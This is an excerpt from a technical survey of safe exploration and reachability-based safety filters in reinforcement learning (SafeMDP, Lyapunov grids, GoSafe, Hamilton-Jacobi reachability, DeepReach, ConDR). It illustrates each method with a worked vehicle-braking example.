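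One remedy is to measure long-run safety directly. A trial of full braking from (12 m, 10 m/s) ends 2 metres from the wall, so the starting state's long-run margin, h = d − v²/10, is 2 metres. At speeds up to 15 m/s, h changes by at most 4 per unit of distance between states (1 from d and 15/5 = 3 from v), so the trial certifies every state within 2/4 = 0.5 of the starting state. But each measurement takes a complete manoeuvre. The alternative is to measure only the present constraint and use a model of the dynamics to check whether the vehicle can keep satisfying it.

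### SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, chose the alternative. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes a finite number of states and a known rule, free of chance, for moving between them. The agent doesn't know the margin q(s), but it can take a noisy measurement of it in any state it visits. A comparable vehicle would know its own brakes but not where the wall is. The algorithm works as follows:

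1. The agent starts in a seed, a set of safe states within which it can travel from any state to any other. One state with an action that leads back to it is enough, such as a parked vehicle.
2. A Gaussian process turns the measurements into a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state. The interval μ(s) ± √β·σ(s) should contain the true margin, and a larger β makes it wider. The algorithm intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower end l(s) never falls and the upper end u(s) never rises.
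3. A state s passes the constraint test if some state s′ in the current safe set has l(s′) − L·‖s − s′‖ ≥ 0. This is the m/L rule with a lower bound in place of an exact measurement.
4. The agent must be able to reach s with one action from the current safe set.
5. It must also be able to return from s to the current safe set, by a path of any length through states that pass the constraint test.
6. Among the states that meet all these conditions, the algorithm looks for expanders, where a measurement as high as u(s) would certify at least one new state. The agent drives to the expander with the widest interval along the shortest safe path, measures there and starts again from step 2. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

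The return test excludes states such as (1.5 m, 10 m/s), which can pass the constraint test but from which the vehicle cannot return to its seed. From (12 m, 10 m/s), braking takes the vehicle through distances between 12 and 2 metres. If the states along the way pass the constraint test and the vehicle can then back away to its seed, the algorithm accepts (12 m, 10 m/s). The algorithm constructs this path entirely from the known dynamics, without using closeness between states.

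Turchetta and colleagues prove two things, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run. The agent never visits a state that breaks the constraint. And after finitely many measurements, it has found every state that a method with the same knowledge could certify from measurements accurate to ε, without misclassifying any unsafe state. Besides a correct L, the proof needs a bound B on the norm of q, a number that says how rough q is by the standards of the Gaussian process. It also needs a very large β,

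β = 2B + 300·Γ·(ln(t/δ))³,

where t is the number of measurements and Γ is the most information that t measurements can give about q. For t = 100, δ = 0.01 and Γ = 50, the interval extends about 3,400 standard deviations to each side of the mean. An agent with such intervals would hardly leave its seed.

In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues therefore set β to 2, so the interval extends about 1.4 standard deviations on each side of the mean. If the Gaussian process describes the margin correctly, the true value at any one state falls below the interval about 8% of the time. They also used the Gaussian process intervals directly to decide which states were safe, and used L only to find expanders.

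The experiment simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, using real elevation data at one-metre resolution. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the constraint limited it to 25°. It did not know the terrain heights in advance. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe climb. Without expanders, exploration was also safe but covered only a small part of this area. A version without the return test soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target, and a version without the slope constraint drove over the edge of a crater. These comparisons show that neither the constraint test nor the return test is sufficient alone.

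### Checking a continuum on a grid

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extends this approach to continuous states and actions and to partly unknown dynamics. The agent starts with a rough model and a policy that works near a target state, and a Gaussian process learns the model's errors.

Lyapunov methods replace the search for return paths with a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If, under the policy, V decreases in one step from every state with V(x) ≤ c except the target, a system that starts in this level set never leaves it, because leaving would require V to rise above c. The system also eventually approaches the target. If the level set lies inside the constraint set, the system is safe for all time. Safety over an infinite future can therefore be proved by checking single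 steps, although the condition must still hold at infinitely many states.

Berkenkamp and colleagues check the condition on a grid fine enough that every state lies within τ of a grid point. They require the drop in V at each grid point to exceed a margin that covers the gaps. Between a grid point and a state at distance τ,

- V itself can differ by L_V·τ,
- the policy's action can differ by L_π·τ, so the state and action together can differ by (1 + L_π)·τ,
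- the next state can then differ by L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, and the value of V there by L_V times as much.

The drop at the grid point must therefore be larger than L_V·(L_f·(1 + L_π) + 1)·τ, where L_V, L_π and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the dynamics. The agent doesn't know the next state exactly, so it calculates the drop using the highest value of V that the confidence interval allows for that state.

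For example, a vehicle might creep towards a parking spot, covering a tenth of the remaining distance x at each step. With V = |x|, L_V = 1, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.1, V drops by 0.1·|x| at each step and the required margin is 2.1·τ. If τ is 1 centimetre, every grid point more than 21 centimetres from the spot passes. Closer in, the drop is too small to pass the test, although the policy still works. The method includes the region where the initial policy is known to work without applying this test to it.

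As data accumulate, the confidence intervals shrink, more grid points pass, and the certified level set grows. The agent may try an exploratory action only if the next state is sure to stay in the level set, from which the current policy can return it to the target. For an idealised version of the algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the certified region is always safe, and that it grows as far as the given Lyapunov function and accuracy allow. But this version has to find the policy with the largest certifiable region, which is intractable. Their practical version improves the policy by gradient descent and then certifies what it can, which preserves the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of full exploration.

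Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables and a motor too weak to lift it from beyond a certain angle. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. The policy was a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons. They say the grid is the part of the method that suffers from the curse of dimensionality. The network's size isn't the main obstacle to larger problems, since the test needs only a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

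### How many measurements exploration needs

In the SafeMDP proof, the bound on the number of measurements contains the number of states in the safe region as a factor, so a finer grid makes it worse. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, remove this factor for systems with known, continuous dynamics and an unknown constraint. Their agent measures only where the confidence interval is at least ε wide. After n measurements, the squared widths add up to at least n·ε². But measuring at an uncertain place yields information, and the total available information limits the sum to C·β·Γ, where C depends only on the noise. Together these give

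n ≤ C·β·Γ / ε².

For the usual smooth Gaussian processes, β·Γ grows more slowly than n, so the inequality fails for large enough n and exploration must stop. The number of state variables still affects Γ, because a margin that can vary in many directions leaves more to learn.

Prajapat and colleagues also use √β = B + 4σ·√(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where σ describes the measurement noise, which is a much smaller confidence factor than SafeMDP's. For B = 1, σ = 0.1, Γ = 50 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 4 standard deviations instead of 3,400. Such intervals are usable, which makes the theorem far more relevant in practice, but they are only as reliable as the assumed value of B.

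Full exploration also requires dynamics that let the agent approach a danger and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the counterexample of a pendulum that can only rotate one way and has an unknown obstacle in its path. The agent can locate the obstacle only by moving the pendulum close to it, and by then a collision is unavoidable. A safe agent would have to leave that region unexplored. To exclude such systems, their theorem assumes that the system can make small corrections in every direction, which they say is true of many cars, wheeled robots and drones.

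The SageMPC algorithm plans a path that visits an informative state and ends in a known safe set, then replans after each measurement. For a car, the safe set can be every stationary state in the certified area, so the car returns to safety by stopping there. This is the stopping-distance test from the wall example, except that an optimiser finds the braking manoeuvre. In simulation, a unicycle robot explored ten randomly generated environments, four times each, without violating a constraint. A simulated car also found its way around unknown obstacles. In the hardest environment it took 146 measurements, and the longest planning computation lasted 0.26 seconds.

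### Safe regions with gaps between them

Methods that extend safety only from known states to nearby ones can't reach a safe region separated from the known one by unsafe states. Suppose a vehicle heading for an obstacle can pass it safely by steering 10° to the left or right, but hits it if it goes straight. If the engineer knows only that steering 10° to the right is safe, no series of small, certified changes leads to the left-hand route.

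SafeOpt tunes a policy's parameters by trying them on the real system. It applies a version of the m/L rule to parameter settings instead of states, and it shares this limitation, finding the best setting only within the safe region connected to its seed. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) extends SafeOpt to reach safe regions across a gap. It defines a setting's margin as the smallest constraint margin during a whole run from a given starting state, so the margin measures long-run safety in the same way as the braking trial from (12 m, 10 m/s).

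GoSafe first tunes the policy within the known region, as SafeOpt does. It then learns which other starting states are safe for the known settings before trying settings outside the region. During these trials, it monitors the system's state and switches to a known setting if the state nears the border of the set from which that setting can still keep the system safe. A run that ends without a switch shows that the new setting is safe, and the algorithm can explore around it.

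If the bounds on the functions are correct and the system can monitor its state continuously, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no run violates a constraint. GoSafe also finds the best setting in all the regions it can reach this way. That setting is the best one overall only if its path stays away from the border where the backup would take over. In the obstacle example, GoSafe would find the left-hand route only if a known setting could rescue the vehicle from every point along it.

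Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm with a hinged pole that the controller has to keep upright. They used it to learn two of the controller's parameters. GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the best in the first, and the pole never dropped. Most of the runs outside the known region ended in an intervention. A standard optimiser without safety guarantees found a similar controller in 28 experiments, 10 of which failed, and a repeat took 18 experiments, 7 of which failed. GoSafe used 100 experiments just to learn where its backup settings worked, so avoiding failures took many more experiments.

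### When the model and the safe region limit each other

An agent with an uncertain model can enter only states that are safe under every possibility the model allows. It therefore collects data only from those states, and the data determine how much the model improves. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, base their method on this mutual dependence between the safe region and the model. Their model assigns a set of possible next states to each state-action pair. A feasible zone is a set of these pairs for which every possible next state satisfies the constraint and has at least one action that forms another pair in the zone.

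Suppose we know only that the vehicle's brakes decelerate it at between 3 and 5 m/s², and that this deceleration depends on speed alone and changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per m/s. At 15 m/s the vehicle must keep 37.5 metres from the wall, in case the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². It drives at 10 m/s with ample room, brakes fully, and measures 5 m/s² at every speed down to zero. The assumed limit on change guarantees at least 4.5 m/s² at speeds up to 15 m/s, so 25 metres are now enough. The larger safe zone allows tests at higher speeds, which improve the model further.

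Yang and colleagues alternate between the two steps, computing the largest zone for the current model and then the least uncertain model from the data in that zone. They prove that the zone never shrinks, the uncertainty never grows, and the process converges to an equilibrium where neither can improve. This equilibrium, rather than the maximal safe set, is the limit of safe exploration. They also prove that expansion requires some form of continuity, because without it data from inside the zone would provide no information about what lies outside. Finding the least uncertain model exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, so their practical version uses an approximation. This version violated no constraints on classic control tasks.

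The method assumes a deterministic environment. Its sets of possible next states could be enlarged to include the effects of random disturbances, but only if those disturbances are bounded. If wind could push the vehicle by any amount, however improbable, every set would contain a collision and the feasible zone would be empty. In such environments an agent can only limit the probability of failure, and Turchetta and colleagues note that each step beyond the known safe set uses up part of the allowed probability.

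### Shared features instead of distance

A linear Markov decision process assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. The weights are the same everywhere, so data from some states help predict others, however far away they are. The wall's long-run margin has this form, h = w₁·d + w₂·v², with unknown weights. A braking trial from (12 m, 10 m/s) stops 2 metres from the wall, and one from (20 m, 10 m/s) stops 10 metres from it. These results give w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.1, which imply that the vehicle needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s, a speed it has never reached.

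With exact measurements, the number of trials needed equals the number of features, regardless of the number of state variables. But the features must be right. If the brakes fade at high speed, the formula still fits both trials perfectly but is wrong at 30 m/s, and the vehicle cannot detect the error from the data.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A learner can also use closeness to decide when to ask a mentor, asking only when it is far from every state it has asked about before. Otherwise it copies the mentor's action from the closest of those states. The supervisors in the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, had to watch every frame.

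The number of questions is limited. Suppose each of the n state variables is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the learner asks the mentor only when its state differs by more than 0.1, in at least one variable, from every state it has already asked about. The state space can be divided into 10ⁿ cells with sides of 0.1. Two states in the same cell never differ by more than 0.1 in any variable, so the learner asks at most once per cell. This limits it to 100 questions with two state variables and a trillion with twelve. Because the limit is fixed, the share of steps with a question tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

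This argument limits the mentor's work but doesn't show that the copied actions are safe. At (11.05 m, 10 m/s), a mentor may let the vehicle coast for one step because it will still have 5 centimetres more than it needs to stop. A learner that copies this action at (10.95 m, 10 m/s) ends up 5 centimetres short and can no longer avoid the wall. To prevent this, the mentor's action must leave enough margin to cover the difference between the two states, which again requires a Lipschitz constant.

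### Whether the premises hold

Finitely many measurements cannot determine L, because the steepest change observed is only a lower bound. At speeds up to 5 m/s, the wall's margin h changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the vehicle adopts L = 2 and later finds a margin of 2 at (24.5 m, 15 m/s), the rule certifies every state within 1, including (23.5 m, 16 m/s). Certifying that state is a false-safe error, because the vehicle needs 25.6 metres to stop and has only 23.5. Choosing L too large avoids such errors but shrinks every certified neighbourhood.

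The norm bound B has the same problem, and so do the Gaussian process's settings, which describe how quickly the margin can vary. Turchetta and colleagues report that they had to tune these settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration, but on a real rover a poor first choice could end the mission.

A safe seed is a milder requirement, because many robots can stay safe by standing still, and engineers often have a controller that works close to one operating point. The requirement is harder to meet for a machine that has to keep moving to stay up, such as an aeroplane.

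Contact between objects breaks the assumption of smooth dynamics. A robot's foot just above the ground keeps moving, while one slightly lower hits the ground and stops almost at once, so two nearly identical states lead to very different speeds a moment later. The required Lipschitz constant L grows without limit as the impact gets shorter. Walking and grasping consist largely of such contacts, and the guarantees in this section don't apply to these tasks unless someone models each kind of contact separately.

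### The cost of covering and the cost of fitting

Even when every premise of the m/L rule holds, certifying a whole region requires enough checked states to cover it. Suppose again that the region is a box in which each of n state variables runs from 0 to 1, and that each checked state certifies all states within 0.05 of it in every coordinate. Each checked state then certifies a cube with sides of 0.1 and a volume of 10⁻ⁿ, so covering the box takes at least 10ⁿ checked states. A regular grid covers it with exactly that many.

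For the wall example, which has two variables, this means 100 points. For the robot arm, which has twelve state variables, it means 10¹² points, which would take 12 days to check at a million per second. A walker with 17 variables would take more than 3,000 years at the same rate. Halving the radius, for instance because L turns out to be twice as large, multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ, or 4,096 for the arm.

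An adaptive grid needs fewer points because states with a large margin certify large neighbourhoods, so only the area near the boundary needs a fine grid. But the boundary of an n-dimensional region has n − 1 dimensions, so the number of points near it still grows exponentially with n. A solver can avoid the grid by checking a condition over whole regions at once, as the section on barrier functions explains.

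Fitting the Gaussian process is a separate computation, and the work it takes depends on the number of measurements, not directly on the number of state variables. The standard method inverts a matrix with one row and one column per measurement, so ten times as many measurements require about a thousand times as much work. The simulated car's 146 measurements require about 3 million operations. With 10,000 measurements, the inversion requires about 10¹² operations, and the matrix alone takes up 800 megabytes.

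Fitting the Gaussian process and checking the grid points can take very different amounts of computation in the same problem. The Mars terrain has 8,400 cells, and SafeMDP took 525 measurements to certify most of the cells it could safely reach. Faster methods for fitting Gaussian processes would let the agent use more data, but they wouldn't reduce the number of grid points to check. A shield that uses a Gaussian process as its model also requires the computation for fitting.

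SageMPC avoids the grid by planning individual paths. Its unicycle, with five state variables, is the largest system in these experiments. But the unknown constraint depended only on the robot's position in the plane, so the agent had to learn a function of two variables. The largest hardware demonstration is the Furuta pendulum with two learned parameters. All four experiments with Gaussian processes set β to 2 or 3 instead of the value in the theorem. This gave a region large enough to be useful, but the proven guarantee for the whole run no longer applied.

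## Computing safety backwards in time

A braking trial measures the long-run margin of a single starting state. If engineers know the dynamics, a computer can calculate the long-run margins of all states together by working backwards from the present margins.

The result is the safety value function V. Its value at a state s is the worst margin that will occur if a controller steers the system as safely as possible from s onwards. That worst margin occurs either now or later, so V satisfies the recursion

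V(s) = min( m(s), maxₐ V(s′) ),

where m(s) is the margin at s and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The computation begins with V₀ = m and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application, called a backup, looks one step further ahead, so Vₖ(s) is the worst margin over the next k steps.

In the wall example, m is the distance d. At the doomed state (1.5 m, 10 m/s), V₀ is 1.5. The best action is always full braking, which leaves the vehicle 0.525 m from the wall after one step, so the first backup lowers the value to 0.525. The second lowers it to −0.4, and this negative value means that a collision is unavoidable. After twenty backups the value reaches −8.5 and stays there. In the equations, the vehicle passes through the wall and stops 8.5 metres behind it, so it needed 8.5 metres more to brake in time. At (12 m, 10 m/s), the value falls from 12 to 2, the same margin that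 a braking trial would measure.

Values at states closer to the boundary take more backups to settle. At (9.9 m, 10 m/s), the value turns negative only at the nineteenth backup, so stopping after ten would misclassify this state as safe.

The recursion resembles the one for ordinary rewards, with a minimum in place of a sum. Suppose one path has margins of 5, 5, −1 and 5 metres and another has a margin of 1 metre at every step. The sums are 14 and 4, so a learner that sums margins prefers the path that goes through the wall. The minima are −1 and 1, so a learner that uses the minimum prefers the safe path.

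The value also differs from a discounted failure probability, which can be close to zero when an inevitable crash is many steps away. At (9.9 m, 10 m/s), V is −0.1 no matter how many steps remain before the crash. Because the recursion uses the best action rather than the one the current policy would choose, a bad policy cannot make a safe state look unsafe.

### Adding a worst-case disturbance

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, use the version of the recursion that allows for disturbances:

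V(s) = min( m(s), maxₐ min_w V(s′) ).

The controller picks an action a, and the disturbance w then takes the most harmful value within a stated bound. If the brakes deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the worst case is 4, and the value at (12 m, 10 m/s) drops from 2 to −0.5. The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set for that bound. The ideal filter now checks the next state under every allowed disturbance and replaces a rejected action with the one that has the highest worst-case value.

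This method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that the recursion turns into when the time step shrinks to zero.

### The cost of a grid

The classical way to compute the backups is to store V at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. With 100 points per axis, the two-dimensional wall example needs 10⁴ points, a six-dimensional system needs 10¹², and a ten-dimensional system needs 10²⁰. At four bytes per value, these grids take 40 kilobytes, 4 terabytes and 400 exabytes of memory.

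Exact solutions extend to systems with more variables only when the system's structure simplifies the problem. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on two aircraft, one trying to collide with the other. Their positions and headings make six variables, but whether they can collide depends only on three relative variables. A three-dimensional grid with 81 points per axis, about 530,000 cells, therefore gives the reference solution for the full six-variable system. The paper's largest test system, a quadrotor with 13 variables, can't be reduced this way and would need about 6 × 10²⁴ cells at the same resolution.

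### Learning the recursion from samples

Reinforcement learning can estimate V from sampled transitions, much as it estimates a critic, but the recursion above has more than one solution, as a critic's does without discounting. For example, if no margin in the region is below −100, the constant function V = −100 satisfies the recursion at every state. Backups that start from the true margins find the right solution, but a network starts from arbitrary values and may settle on a wrong one.

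Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor. With the best action and positive values for safety, their recursion is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·m(s) + γ·min( m(s), maxₐ V(s′) ).

If two guesses for V differ by at most e, they differ by at most γ·e after one backup. This property, called contraction, makes repeated backups converge to the same solution from any initial guess. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the run continues after each step and notes that the solution approaches the true V as γ approaches 1.

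For any smaller γ, however, the recursion computes something else. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, write out the discounted value in continuous time. In steps, it is the smallest value, over all later times t, of

(1 − γ)·Σₖ₍ₖ₌₀…ₜ₋₁₎ γᵏ·mₖ + γᵗ·mₜ,

along the best path. The weights add up to 1, so each of these values is an average of margins, and an average cannot be lower than the worst margin in it. The exact discounted value is therefore never below the true one, and whenever it gets a state's safety wrong, the error is a false-safe one.

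At 10 m/s, the discounted boundary with γ = 0.99 lies 9.31 metres from the wall instead of 10. A vehicle that starts braking there hits the wall at 2.6 m/s, even though the computation contains no learning error. With γ = 0.999, the boundary is at 9.93 metres.

Moving γ closer to 1 makes learning more sensitive to errors. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a general bound for such recursions. If each backup introduces an error of at most δ and the policy always picks the best action for the current estimate, the policy's value can be up to 2γδ/(1 − γ)² below the optimum. For γ = 0.99 and an error of one millimetre, that is 19.8 metres. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but the bound grows a hundredfold when γ rises to 0.999. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted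 recursion that leaves the zero level set unchanged, and reports close agreement with grid solutions.

Kim and Kim instead reduce the discounting during training, raising the equivalent per-step γ from 0.905 to 0.9999. Their method needs no model of the dynamics. One network learns V and a second learns how fast V changes under each action. The filter then picks the action closest to the nominal one among those that don't make V fall too fast. The section on safety layers explains this type of correction.

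Kim and Kim checked accuracy on a mass that has to stay between two walls, a system with a known formula for V. In plots, the learned functions closely matched the formula at four different time steps. No formula exists for an inverted double pendulum or a one-legged hopping robot, so they counted failures while an agent learned a task behind the filter. There were far fewer than with the competing methods. They also counted how often no action met the filter's condition. This never happened in a million calls on each of three simpler systems, but it happened 2,343 times on the hopper. With an exact, undiscounted V, some action always meets the condition in a safe state, so in each of those calls either the hopper could no longer avoid failure or the networks were wrong.

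*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the number of samples these methods need as a limitation when a real system allows few attempts. The survey also notes that handling disturbances requires learning an additional model or policy.

### Training against an adversary

When the system faces disturbances, the discounted recursion takes a minimum over disturbances as well as a maximum over actions (*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In adversarial reinforcement learning, one network is trained to control the system and another to choose disturbances that make it fail. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports that two such methods, ISAACS and MAGICS, produced filters that kept a four-legged robot with 36 state variables upright while people pulled hard on it.

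If the disturbance network misses an effective attack, the learned value V will be too high. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) add in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* that errors can build up because the value, the controller and the disturbance network all change during training and each depends on the other two. In their comparison on a 13-variable quadrotor flying through a gate, ISAACS classified 68% of the state space as safe, but its controller failed from every randomly drawn starting state.

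### Training on the differential equation

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, avoids both the discount and the sampled runs. It trains a network to satisfy the differential equation directly. Let τ be the time remaining and V(τ, x) the worst margin within that time. If the state x changes at the rate f(x, a, w), then

max( ∂V/∂τ − H, V − m ) = 0, with V(0, x) = m(x) and H = maxₐ min_w ∇V·f(x, a, w).

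H is the rate at which V changes along the motion when the controller and the disturbance both play their best.

In the wall example, the solution until the vehicle stops is V = d − vτ + 2.5τ². The derivative of V is 1 with respect to distance d and −τ with respect to speed v. Since d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u, H is the maximum of −v − τu over the possible values of u. Full braking, u = −5 m/s², gives this maximum, −v + 5τ. This equals ∂V/∂τ, so the equation holds. For the doomed state, V is 0.525 at τ = 0.1 s and −8.5 at τ = 2 s, matching the backups.

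The time horizon has to be long enough. With τ = 1 s, the formula gives d − 7.5 at 10 m/s. A vehicle 8 metres from the wall therefore counts as safe because it doesn't reach the wall within one second, although it needs 10 metres to stop.

DeepReach samples random times and states, computes the left-hand side of the equation (the residual) at each sample, and adjusts the network to bring the residual closer to zero. Training starts at τ = 0, where the solution is known, and gradually extends to longer times. The method needs a model but doesn't need a grid, crashes or labelled states.

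Without further help, it can converge to a badly wrong solution. When Lee and colleagues trained it on a vertically moving drone, it classified almost the entire state space as safe, but its controller failed from 81% of those states. Later versions also train on simulated runs, which supply approximate values at some states.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Training reduces the average error over sampled states, but a filter depends on the errors at the boundary of the learned safe set. Suppose a network places the wall's boundary correctly except at speeds between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s, where it is 20 centimetres too close to the wall. The network misclassifies only 0.01% of the states with distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s.

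If a policy drives the vehicle up to the boundary of the learned safe set at 10 m/s, the filter still accepts that speed 9.8 m from the wall. After two steps of full braking, the vehicle has slowed to 9 m/s but has left the set, and it later hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. A policy that always approaches at this speed will crash every time. No action could have kept the vehicle in the set, so the set is not control-invariant.

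The zero level set is trustworthy if the learned function V̂ satisfies one inequality at every state with V̂ ≥ 0:

V̂(s) ≤ min( m(s), maxₐ min_w V̂(s′) ).

The present margin is then non-negative, and some action leads to a state whose V̂ is at least as high, whatever the disturbance does. The same holds at every later state, so the system can stay in the set forever. This doesn't require V̂ to be accurate, and a V̂ that is far too low only makes the filter more cautious.

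### One-sided training

DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only positive ones can push V above its true value. Givens and colleagues built ConDR to treat them differently. The network's output has the form

V̂(τ, x) = m(x) − τ·(a positive number),

so V̂ can never exceed the present margin. The main training penalty applies only where ∂V̂/∂τ − H is greater than −ε, which pushes the residual below zero with some room to spare. On its own this penalty would favour a network that calls every state unsafe, so a second one requires at least one half of the equation to be nearly tight.

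Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation lies between V − ε·τ and V, so it has no false-safe errors. If the residual is at most −ε everywhere, the result also holds for an inaccurate model, as long as the true and modelled H differ by at most ε. In the wall example, with ε = 0.02 m/s and a horizon of 2 seconds, the added caution is at most 4 centimetres of distance. This margin covers brakes up to 0.01 m/s² weaker than the model assumes, so protection against seriously worn brakes would need a much larger ε.

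These guarantees don't extend to a trained network, which solves the shifted equation only approximately. By construction, the network gives a negative value to any state that already breaks the constraint, so it never labels such a state safe. It can still wrongly label a state safe if that state satisfies the constraint now but leads to failure later. Training makes these false-safe errors less common, but ruling them out would require checking the residual at every state. The section on barrier functions covers machine-checked proofs for this task.

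In the six-variable problem with two aircraft, ConDR misclassified 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues then tested both as filters against a trained pursuer. The aircraft collided in 16% of runs with no filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. All of these collisions were avoidable, because every run started from a state that the exact solution had confirmed as safe. The filter acts only when the learned value has fallen to zero, and it then derives every evasive turn from the slope of the learned function, so both the sign of the value and the slope must be right.

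When the loss function omitted the second penalty, the network for the three-variable version classified every state as unsafe, so it made no false-safe errors. But when used as a filter, it led to collisions in 35% of runs from safe starts, about twice as many as with no filter.

The 13-variable quadrotor has no exact solution to compare with, so Givens and colleagues tested the two halves of the equation at 200,000 random points. They found violations in the dangerous direction at 3% of the points for ConDR and 49% for DeepReach. Such a sample supports a statistical correction of the level set (see the section on statistical guarantees), but it does not prove that the inequality holds everywhere. Givens and colleagues also ran the filters from starting states that nobody had verified as safe, so some collisions may have been unavoidable. The collision rate was 8.5% without a filter, 8.1%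 with DeepReach and 5.2% with ConDR.

### Working backwards one window at a time

DeepReach also depends on accurate slopes during training, which are hard to learn where V has kinks. Feng and colleagues replace slopes with comparisons. In their systems, actions and disturbances enter the equations of motion linearly, so in continuous time the best choice always lies at a limit, such as full braking or full acceleration. For each motor command, they hold the others fixed, evaluate the network at the next states produced by the two extreme values, and keep the better extreme. A robot arm with six torques needs 12 evaluations, compared with 10¹² for a full search.

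Training works backwards from the end of the horizon in short windows. In each window, a policy network learns to imitate target actions supplied by the comparisons, and the value network then learns from single backups and longer simulated runs. Further runs correct the values, with an extra penalty for false-safe errors. The values are then fixed and become the starting point for the next earlier window. Fixing them keeps errors at the far end of the horizon from shifting while the rest of the network trains on them.

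The largest test had 80 state variables, one of which the controller could not influence. This system has an exact solution because it splits into small independent parts. The method misclassified 2.1% of the unsafe states as safe, about the same as a version of DeepReach that also trains on simulated runs, while ISAACS misclassified 26%. The method didn't exploit the system's structure, so the result shows that the training can handle 80 variables, though a robot with 80 strongly coupled variables could be harder.

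On the other tasks, Feng and colleagues simulated their own controller and opponent from 100,000 random starts. For two cars that had to pass each other at a bottleneck, they chose starts that were safe by construction, and 286 runs failed. The false-safe rate is the share of failed runs that the network had predicted to be safe, and it is 100% here because the network predicted every start to be safe. In the quadrotor task, the controller succeeded from only 4.8% of starts, since failure was unavoidable from most of them, but this was still a higher rate than any competing method achieved. A successful run proves the start safe only against that opponent and for the length of the run.

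Feng and colleagues also trained a filter for a simulated racing car. Its input was a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image of the track, plus the car's speed and a few other measurements. With the filter, the car averaged 9.17 m/s and had no collisions in 50 runs of 40 seconds on unseen tracks, whereas 48% of runs without the filter ended in a collision. Zero collisions in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6%. A physical model car using the filter completed ten laps of a new track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision, after it had hit something three times in its first lap without the filter. The car relied on an external motion-capture system for its position.

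Lee and colleagues also work backwards through time, but obtain a contraction without discounting. Their recursion is

V(x, t) = min( m(x), (1 − β)·V(x, t + Δt) + β·maxₐ V(x + f(x, a)·Δs, t) ), with β = Δt/(Δt + Δs).

The first value on the right comes from the next moment in time, which a network has already learned. The second comes from the present moment, at a state a short move away. If the two step sizes are equal, β is 0.5, and the earlier bound for a training error of one millimetre falls from 19.8 metres to 4 millimetres. This bound covers only a single moment, and errors can still add up from one moment to the next. Lee and colleagues prove that, without disturbances, the exact scheme converges to the true, undiscounted V as both steps shrink to zero.

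For each training state, Contract2Reach computes V from the recursion and from a simulated run, then trains on the lower value. On the vertical drone, which has an exact solution computable on a grid, 0.06% of the states it classified as safe turned out to fail, compared with 1.4% for the DeepReach version with simulated runs.

On a 40-variable system with a known solution, the ranking depended on the measure. The DeepReach version had fewer false-safe states than Contract2Reach, 0.25% against 3.0%. But across two-dimensional slices of the state space, the DeepReach boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72% of slices and was missing entirely in 9%, compared with 27% and zero for Contract2Reach. The faulty slices take up almost none of the 40-dimensional volume, so random sampling rarely reaches them. A 13-variable quadrotor has no reference boundary, and the only test was simulated runs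 from a million random starts, which could have missed errors of this sort.

### Safety filters in a learned latent space

All these computations need a margin and a way to predict the next state. A robot that sees only camera images has neither, so a latent safety filter learns both, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes. A world model compresses each image into a latent state, as LS³ does, and predicts how that state changes under each action. A classifier trained on labelled images of failures provides the margin. Reinforcement learning then applies the discounted recursion inside the world model, without moving the robot. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes a robot arm that learned not to spill the contents of a container, a rule that is hard to write as a formula.

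V now describes the world model rather than the robot. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically certify the true system, and that a filter can distinguish states only by the information that the compression keeps. If the compression drops the vehicle's speed, even a perfect solution of the recursion cannot compensate for the missing information.

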